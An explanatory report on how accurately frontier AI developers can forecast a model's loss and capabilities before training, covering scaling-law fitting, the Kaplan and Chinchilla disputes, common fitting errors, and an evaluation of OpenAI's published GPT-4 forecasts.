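# How well frontier AI developers predict their own models' capabilities before training

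## What it means to predict a model before training it

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. They write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies can afford to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, puts the computing cost of one frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Before spending that money, the developer, meaning the company or state programme that trains the model, tries to predict what the model will be able to do from the results of smaller, cheaper models.

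Developers can forecast a model's average error in predicting text quite closely. They are much worse at forecasting which particular skills the model will have and how strong each will be, yet governments worry about particular skills, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a weapon.

### How a developer makes a model

A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running text through the model, measuring how badly it predicts that text, and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve slightly.

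Before the main run, a developer trains many small models to learn which data, designs and settings work. People in the industry often call these "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. These runs and other research account for most of the spending on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models made up only 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars, and the remainder also includes the cost of generating training data and training models that are never released.

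The trial runs behind a forecast can use far less computing than the training runs they help predict. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained sixteen small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Together, the sixteen used less than 1% of the computing used to train the two targets. Forecasts of this kind depend on the small models sharing the targets' design and mixture of training data, as these did. If the developer changes either for the large run, the small runs become much weaker evidence.

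The developer then starts pretraining, the general first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In practice the developer gets one attempt, since nobody repeats a run that large just to try different settings.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but awkward to use for anything else. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including further training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results, then connect the model to tools such as web search and release it.

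A developer could make a prediction at any point in this sequence, but the available evidence varies greatly. Before the trial runs, the developer has little evidence beyond the record of earlier models. During pretraining it can watch the model improve, and after pretraining it can test the base model. This report is concerned with forecasts made after the trial runs and before the main run, when the developer has the best evidence it can get cheaply and has not yet paid for the main run.

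A forecast made before training has to extrapolate from small models to a large one, and then from the base model to the finished product. Trial runs are mostly evidence about the first step. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially with no change in the computing used for pretraining, so two models pretrained with similar amounts of computing may score very differently. The second step has probably become more important, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use.

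### Compute, loss, benchmarks and thresholds

**Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 7-billion-parameter model that Bhagia and colleagues studied, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public record in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second without stopping, they would need around two billion years to get through it.

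**Loss** is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, or token, over millions of tokens, and lower is better. Each error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. After "happy birthday to", a decent model might give "you" a probability of 95%, and if "you" does come next, the error is about 0.05. After "my neighbour's name is", it might give the right name only 1%, for an error of about 4.6. Loss never falls to zero, because some text, like the neighbour's name, is unpredictable.

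A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. As with the written part of a driving test, a high score is some evidence of ability but doesn't guarantee it. Two benchmarks that come up often are MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability that a developer, regulator or rival state treats as a reason to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new protective measures.

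The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks tend to be vague. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, sets its thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a defined route to catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparative assessment of AI companies' safety practices, found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. When a threshold is vague, nobody can tell afterwards whether a prediction about crossing it was right.

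### Four tests of a forecast

A forecast before training, in the sense that allows anyone to judge a developer's foresight, has to pass four tests:

- It is specific. It names the model, the quantity and a number or range.
- The developer records it in advance, before anyone knows the result.
- It uses only information that existed before the full training run.
- Somebody scores it afterwards, and reports the misses along with the hits.

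A specific forecast needs a precise definition of the predicted event, which is hard to write in advance. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to identify when small language models acquire the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The researchers decided beforehand that this happened when a model's score reached half of the highest value in that training run. In one of the five series of models, an outlier late in training made the definition unusable, though it had nothing to do with the models' ability to copy sequences. The researchers replaced the definition with one based on absolute score levels. If a definition fixed in advance can fail for a simple skill in a tiny model, a phrase like "significantly better at biology" is even less likely to work. A specific forecast also has to say which stage of the model it concerns. Bhagia and colleagues, for example,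 compared their predictions with the target models after the first stage of pretraining and before the second.

Recording a forecast in advance matters because there are so many ways to make one. MIT News, reporting on work by researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, put the number of ways to construct a scaling law in the thousands. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a score, to compute, model size or amount of data. With that much choice, somebody who already knows the result can nearly always find a formula that would have predicted it. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their curves only to small models, but they also compared several versions of the method against the large models' real scores. That is a good way to develop a method, but it is weaker evidence of how well a developer would have done if it had to choose one version beforehand.

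Restricting forecasts to information available before training excludes some useful work. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a technique that tracks a model partway through training and projects its accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing alternatives. A developer could use this to stop a disappointing run early or prepare its safety tests, but only after the run has begun and part of the money has been spent.

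Outsiders probably never get to check much of the forecasting done inside companies. Under its framework, Meta outlines the "anticipated capabilities" of each frontier model, picks out comparable existing models and monitors the new one against them during development. These early expectations may be good, but outsiders can't judge them unless Meta publishes both the expectations and the outcomes. The clearest published example of a developer doing this is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives predicted and actual loss and scores on programming problems.

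Several other activities resemble forecasting before training but fail at least one of the criteria. Testing a finished model, for example, measures its capabilities rather than predicting them. Testing can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but by then the model exists, and somebody may steal or misuse it.

Extending an industry trend comes closer to predicting a model before training it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rank in a public contest of chatbots, then uses that rank to predict its benchmark scores. Such a projection can be specific, and anyone can score it later. But it describes the typical leading model at a given date and uses no information about the data, design or trial runs of a particular developer's next model, so it would miss an unusual one.

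Public forecasts by executives, such as human-level AI within three years, are the least useful kind of prediction because they usually name no model, test or score. Claims that progress is "predictable" also deserve some care. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model to reach the same capabilities. It also calls Meta's path "predictable and efficient". The comparison of recipes is informative, but the announcement gives no score that Meta had predicted for Muse Spark and then checked.

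### What one might try to predict

Loss is the easiest target to predict. It averages over many small predictions, so luck mostly cancels out, and it changes smoothly as models grow. Scaling laws for it are well established. But loss means little to people outside the field, and even for researchers it can be a poor guide to performance. In one comparison in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, the ranking of a mixed group of reasoning models by loss correlated only weakly with their ranking by performance (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

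An average score over many benchmarks comes next. It is in units that people care about, and it keeps some of the benefit of averaging, because an unexpectedly high score on one test can offset an unexpectedly low score on another. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found clearer trends in scores pooled across dozens of benchmarks than in scores on individual tasks.

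Predictions for a single task lack that protection. Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy to within 2 percentage points on four of their eight multiple-choice tests, and their average error over all eight was about 4 points. Those results are respectable, but they come from fairly small models and from tests on which even the trial models could make some progress.

Dangerous skills are harder to predict because small models may fail at them every time, which leaves no trend to extend. OpenAI left the 15 hardest programming problems out of its forecast groups for GPT-4. Some skills also seem to appear abruptly. Researchers call a skill emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. Dangerous skills are also hard to measure. In 2025 several developers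 released models with additional safeguards because, even with the finished models, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer that cannot tell whether an existing model crosses a threshold is unlikely to do better with a model it has not yet trained.

A model's effects in the world are the hardest to predict, because they also depend on who gets access to the model, what they try to do with it, and what obstacles they face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. It concludes that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark scores were easy to predict.

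### Who needs the forecast

A forecast is most immediately useful to the developer, which must decide whether to pay for the training run. A forecast of loss may be nearly enough for this purpose. It shows whether the training recipe still works at larger scale, and if the loss departs from the prediction during the run, engineers have an early sign that something has broken. The developer's safety staff need forecasts of particular skills, because tests for weapons knowledge and protections against theft take time to prepare and should be ready when the model is finished.

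Governments have also begun to ask for forecasts. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", where appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) argues that companies should tell at least their home governments how capable they expect a model to be and whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold, along with the planned dates, compute and data. Officials could then compare these items and question, for example, a modest capability forecast for a model with a very large compute budget. Belfield thinks this would take companies little extra work, because those that keep their other promises should already have such predictions.

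Developers should predict a model's capabilities before training it, but their predictions may not be accurate. The lay summary of *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* says that developers "struggle to predict what their finished product will actually be able to do". Belfield accepts that surprises will happen and wants companies to explain how they will watch for them during training.

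Other proposals would rely more heavily on forecasts. A European Commission taskforce has discussed combining different companies' estimates of when AI systems will reach riskier levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving automated forecasting systems access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes, and using their probabilities to trigger regulation. Accuracy on dangerous skills matters more as more decisions depend on these forecasts, and accuracy on loss is a poor substitute for it.

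A rival state also wants to predict what a developer's next model will be able to do, but it has much less evidence. It worries that another country's next model might suddenly have a decisive military or cyber ability that the last one lacked. It cannot see the developer's trial runs or private forecasts, and if the developer itself cannot tell whether the model will have that ability, stealing its forecast would not answer the question.

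## Predicting loss from small training runs

To forecast loss, a developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to the size of the large model. Under good conditions, the prediction is within 1% of the actual loss for a model trained with hundreds of times more compute. But a 1% error can be a sizeable share of the improvement from the added compute. Most of a modern model's loss comes from unpredictable text, so even a hundredfold increase in compute may lower loss by only 4 to 6%.

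### Fitting the curve

The simplest scaling law for loss has one variable:

L(C) = aC^b + c

For GPT-4, OpenAI used a formula of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which L would approach with unlimited compute. The term aC^b is the reducible loss, the part that more training can still remove. It shrinks as compute grows because the exponent b is negative, and a sets its overall size. If b is −0.15, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss.

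Small runs are usually far above the floor, on the steep part of the curve, so many values of c fit them about equally well. This uncertainty about c causes most of the trouble with long extrapolations.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) describe the whole procedure in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They first trained 435 models with 10 million to 500 million parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They varied the number of layers, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters) and other settings. They kept the models with the lowest loss for their compute, threw out a group that did suspiciously well, and picked four configurations, from 11 million to 411 million parameters, that followed the trend of the rest.

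They then trained these four on the text they wanted to study, and trained the smallest a second time on sixteen times as much text. Their formula has an extra term for the ratio of tokens to parameters, because developers now often train a smallish model on far more text than is efficient, to make it cheaper to run afterwards. They used a standard curve-fitting program to find the constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. The five runs took about 100 hours of processor time, and they used them to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That model used about 300 times as much compute as the five runs together, and the prediction was within 0.7%. The error for a 6.9-billion-parameter model was also 0.7%.

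The factor of 300 excludes the compute used in the earlier search. Training a single model at the top of the search's size range takes more compute than all five runs. Gadre and colleagues had also trained versions of both large models by the time they settled on the four small ones, so their result is better evidence about the method than about anyone's ability to predict a model's loss before training it.

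### Dividing compute between size and data

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A forecast of loss depends on this choice, because a model that is too large or too small for the compute budget will have a higher loss than a well-proportioned one.

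Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave the first influential formulas for predicting a language model's loss in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute. Doubling the number of parameters cut loss by about 5%. Their formulas had no term for irreducible loss. They accepted that loss must level off eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as only C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were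 each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later a team at DeepMind disagreed. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with two variables:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, like c above. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited number of training tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks as N or D grows, while A and B set how large it is to begin with. The fitting program estimates all five constants from the small runs.

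The formula also gives the best way to divide compute between model size and data. For a given compute budget C, loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, both exponents are about a half. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

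They then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and it did better on nearly every task they measured. They had correctly predicted before training which of the two models would be better, but that is easier than predicting the loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers normally raise it gradually at the start of a run, which they call warmup, and lower it towards the end. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by approximately recreating Kaplan's set-up and correcting it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The recreation gave an exponent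 of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before a later adjustment. Counting the computation in the model's final layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Shortening the warmup, which had taken up most of the useful training time of the smallest models, lowered it to 0.60. Properly reducing the learning rate at the end of each run, which Hoffmann's team had thought important, lowered it only to 0.57. Choosing the batch size and related settings separately for each model size lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.52, even without reducing the learning rate at the end.

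Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial results for models as small as Kaplan's. They counted parameters as Kaplan had, leaving out the embedding parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

Both explanations involve errors that are large in tiny models and shrink as models grow. For example, leaving out the final layer understates the compute of Porian's smallest model by about 90% and that of the larger models by about 10%. Because these errors vary with model size, they change the slope of the curve rather than just moving it up or down, so predictions get worse the further a developer extrapolates. A line with the wrong slope can still fit the data closely. In Porian and colleagues' recreation of Kaplan's result, such a line explained at least 99.8% of the variation.

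### Two forecasts from the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model the size of Chinchilla, N^α is about 4,870, so the loss from limited size is 406.4 ÷ 4,870, or 0.083. D^β is about 2,520, so the loss from limited data is 410.7 ÷ 2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Four researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the runs from a published chart, using the position and colour of each dot. Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table compares the two sets of constants at Chinchilla's size and at ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the compute.

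| Constants | Parameters and tokens | Floor | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

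The two forecasts for the larger model differ by 0.07, or about 4%. That difference is more than half of the reduction in loss that either fit predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, which is 0.12 with the first set of constants and 0.09 with the second.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The first was rounding. The original team's files gave β as 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the loss from limited data by about 13% at typical sizes. With the unrounded constants, the original forecasts become 1.92 and 1.81. The second was that the fitting program stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

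Without the rounding error, the two fits agree almost exactly on small models. Both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Their predictions differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's size and by 0.08 at ten times that size. One fit has a higher loss floor but a data term that shrinks faster, and these differences cancel almost exactly until the models get large.

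The early stop also made the original fit look far more precise than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent from this method, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports that a more exact recovery of the data from the same chart gave a range more than forty times wider, centred on about 0.50.

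Hoffmann's practical advice has held up well. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the advice still holds when the details of the analysis change. How fast to grow the model as compute increases depends only on the relative size of α and β, but the predicted loss depends on all five constants. At large sizes it depends mostly on the floor, which small runs measure worst.

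### What breaks a fit

Poor tuning of the small models may harm these predictions the most. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the losses followed no usable curve. With 64 combinations a rough curve appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the settings tried at random came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

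A developer that spends the same effort on tuning at every size will therefore leave its smallest models furthest from their best. Their losses will be too high, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic. The usual signs are small runs that scatter widely around the curve, or losses that keep falling as tuning continues. Tuning the small models more thoroughly takes fairly little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

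Using too few model sizes causes a different problem. The one-variable formula has three constants, so its curve can usually pass exactly through three points even if the formula is wrong. The choice of runs can also change the result. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and refitted several sets of runs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for large models came out below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Dropping every model above about 100 million parameters also shifted the result substantially. A developer can check for this weakness by refitting the curve without its largest trial runs and seeing whether it still predicts them.

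The curve may no longer apply if the training data changes, because its constants are specific to the text and tokenizer used to fit it. Gadre and colleagues trained models on English web pages and tried to predict their loss on other material. The predictions were often poor for computer code but good for German. If a developer adds much more code to the final training mixture, it needs new small runs on that mixture.

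The effect of repeated data is harder to detect in advance. The two-variable formula counts every token as new, and Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs made less than one full pass through their data. Li and colleagues cite later studies in which repeated text followed a different pattern, and each repetition helped less. Small runs need so little text that they may never repeat any. If a developer then runs short of text for the main run and repeats the same material several times, the loss will probably be higher than forecast.

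It is less clear how the curve changes when a developer changes the model's architecture (its internal design). Li and colleagues cite one early study in which better designs lowered the whole curve without changing its slope, and a later one suggesting larger effects. A few new runs would be enough to place the curve again if its slope stayed the same, but with larger effects the developer would have to repeat the whole series. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied the related problem of predicting benchmark scores, and found that fitted formulas made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families and designs.

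Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where they put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. The design with these layers before each block of computation did better at every size they tested. When they allowed each design its own floor, the loss at which its curve levels off, the extended curves predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it. When they assumed a shared floor, the curves predicted that it never would, and small runs could not show which assumption was right.

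### How far small experiments can be trusted

Researchers have not agreed on how far they can extend a scaling law. Li and colleagues found that most of the 51 papers they surveyed included no meaningful check of their scaling laws. Only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and 28 described their curve-fitting method.

The formula itself may also be wrong, according to *Skaling*, a paper by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026). They fitted Hoffmann's formula to two large sets of training runs. Within the range of those runs, it explained more than 99% of the variation in loss. For models larger than any in the fit and trained on more data, the average error was 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other. When the team fitted only the cheapest runs, as a developer trying to save money might, the errors rose to 9.8% and 14.6%. Errors that large exceed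 the entire reduction in loss that the Chinchilla constants predict from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Videau and colleagues think the trouble is that Hoffmann's formula simply adds the effects of size and data. In their runs, increasing both together helped more than the formula allows. They propose raising the sum to a power:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula, but their fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, the change cut the error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other set it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and it made little difference on the original Chinchilla measurements. The change looks like a real improvement, but a developer would need to test it on its own models before relying on it.

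Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant and fitting only the one-variable curve. Videau and colleagues report that frontier developers rely almost entirely on this approach. In their tests, fitting a separate curve for each ratio predicted the most expensive runs with an average error of 1.0%, compared with 2.3% for Hoffmann's formula and 0.6% for their own. Near the most efficient ratios, the simple curve was the most accurate. A developer that sticks to a known recipe therefore has an easier forecasting problem than the academic literature might suggest, but it can't use the curve to predict the effect of changing the ratio.

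Even with a well-tuned series of runs, developers can't reliably estimate the floor until the curve begins to flatten. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because each sample gave a different floor. Neither their runs nor those of Videau and colleagues reached the point where the curve flattens. On one of Videau and colleagues' data sets, the estimated floor fell from 0.45 under Hoffmann's formula to 0.03 under their own, and they warn against taking the lower number literally. Lourie and colleagues conclude that their small-scale laws worked across about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, they say developers should use the laws to understand how a design behaves, without treating the extrapolated loss as exact.

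Longer extrapolations can succeed, since Gadre and colleagues achieved errors of 0.7% at 300 times the compute. However, their trial models were larger than most of Lourie's, and they had searched hard for good ones. All of this research also used models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest models in Videau and colleagues' tests had 25 billion parameters and used less than 7 × 10²² operations, while Grok 4 used several thousand times more. Developers can do much larger trial runs than academics can, so they don't have to extrapolate as far.

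## Testing a published forecast: GPT-4

The best-documented forecast by a frontier developer is still the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss and its success at writing short programs, and both predictions were close to the results. However, it published them as charts with few of the underlying numbers, and it left out the hardest programming problems.

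OpenAI made these predictions partly to check that settings chosen on small models would also work on a large one. About a year earlier, it had trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of its rebuilt training system and fixed some bugs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. This implies its forecasts for earlier models were worse or didn't exist, so we can infer little from GPT-4 about how often such forecasts succeed.

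### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted the one-variable curve from the previous section to models it had trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured loss on a large internal codebase that was absent from the training data, so no model could do well by memorising it. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the extended curve, at just over one bit per word, about the uncertainty of a coin toss.

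OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 10,000, much further than the factor of 300 in Gadre and colleagues' work. It had some advantages, since it had designed its training system to behave predictably at different sizes and used the same method throughout. But the quality of the forecast is hard to judge, because OpenAI describes the accuracy as high without giving a percentage error or the fitted constants. An error of 1% would matter, but it would be hard to see on the chart.

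### The programming forecast

Each problem in HumanEval asks for a short function in the programming language Python, and automatic tests check whether the function works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI predicted pass rates from models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here E is the average over a group of problems, C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. The left-hand side is the average of the natural logarithms of the pass rates on each problem, with the minus sign removed. It is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. According to the formula, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute.

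Logarithms make the progress of weak models visible. A rise in a model's pass rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% barely changes its average score, but it changes the logarithm as much as a rise from 10% to 100% would. There is also a reason to expect a smooth curve, which is that a model has to get a long series of tokens right to write a working program. Its chance of producing any particular program is the product of its chances on each token. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, and loss is the average of such log probabilities with the sign reversed.

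Suppose α is 0.5 and k is 0.2. OpenAI didn't publish its values, so these are only for illustration. The last column of the table converts the average logarithm back into a typical pass rate.

| Compute, as a share of the full run | Average of −log(pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | 3.15 | 4% |
| One thousandth | 1.99 | 14% |
| All of it | 0.50 | 61% |

Before the full run, a developer would have only the first two rows. Between those two trial models, the typical pass rate rose by about 9 percentage points with a tenfold increase in compute. If the developer assumed the same gain for each of the next three tenfold increases, it would predict about 42%, while the formula gives 61%. The formula's forecast is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the larger trial model had scored 15% instead of 13.7%, the prediction for the full model would have been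 66%.

The typical pass rate is a geometric mean, which can differ a lot from an ordinary average. A model that solves one problem 2% of the time and another 98% of the time has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 14%, the same as a model that solves each problem 14% of the time. OpenAI therefore didn't forecast the HumanEval score that most people quote for GPT-4, which was 67%, up from 48% for GPT-3.5.

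The method also doesn't work for a pass rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. It dropped the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them.

OpenAI published a chart for only the third-easiest group, and called those predictions "very accurate". It reported that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI did not explain why. The sorting may have contributed, because the easiest group would tend to include problems that suited the small models unusually well, and a larger model might not share that advantage.

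An error of that kind is fairly harmless, since it makes a model look more capable than it is. The 15 excluded problems matter more, because small models almost always failed them and a safety team would need advance warning if a large model could suddenly solve them. OpenAI suspected that its formula held for every HumanEval problem but could not test this on the hardest ones.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a way to measure even tiny pass rates by sampling a model's answers until one passes. The researchers used it to predict the programming performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05% before training it. But on some tasks, performance improved faster and faster with size, and the standard formula didn't fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar formula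 and found its forecasts useful only when the trial models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI's trial models had a thousandth or less, so other developers might not be able to repeat its result with trial models that small.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also gave an example of a skill that simple extrapolation would have predicted badly. The example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which models get worse as they grow. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a woman pays $100 for a 5% chance of winning $200, and she wins. The bet was still bad, because it returned only $10 on average. Larger models had been more likely to get such questions wrong, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

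OpenAI didn't explain the reversal, though it noted that Wei and colleagues had recently found something similar. The likely cause is the design of the task. The prompt gives several worked examples before the real question, and in all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The examples fit two rules equally well, judging a bet by its average return or by whether the person won. A very small model learns neither rule and answers roughly at random. A somewhat larger one learns the easier rule, going by whether the person won, which gives the wrong answer to the real question. A model that can reliably work out the average return may follow the correct rule instead.

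If this explanation is right, the scores fell because one skill improved before another. Nothing in the small models' results showed when the second skill would appear, and a curve fitted to their scores would have pointed down. OpenAI doesn't report making a forecast for this task, so the result isn't a failed prediction, but it does show that a clear trend across several models may not hold for the next one.

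### How the forecasts do on the four tests

Both forecasts were specific, since each used a fitted curve to predict a single value on a defined measure for a named model. But OpenAI published neither the predicted values nor ranges around them. Without a range set in advance, nobody can say how large a miss would have counted as a failure.

The timing of OpenAI's predictions is less clear than the launch announcement suggests. The announcement says that OpenAI predicted the loss "in advance", while the technical report says that it made the prediction shortly after the run started. OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, which could also mean during the run. Neither document mentions a public or independent record of the predictions. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, so OpenAI had known the results for about seven months when outsiders heard about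 the forecasts.

The forecasts could still be valid even if they were made after training began. OpenAI says that it used no partial results to predict the loss and only information from before training to predict the HumanEval score. If so, both forecasts pass the third test, but outsiders can't check this. A dated record would have settled the question and ruled out the possibility that OpenAI tried several formulas and kept the one that worked.

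OpenAI scored its forecasts, and it deserves some credit for reporting the miss on the easiest problems. But it gave no measure of error for any of the six groups. It described HumanEval as one of the more interpretable measures it wanted to predict, but didn't say whether it had tried to predict any others.

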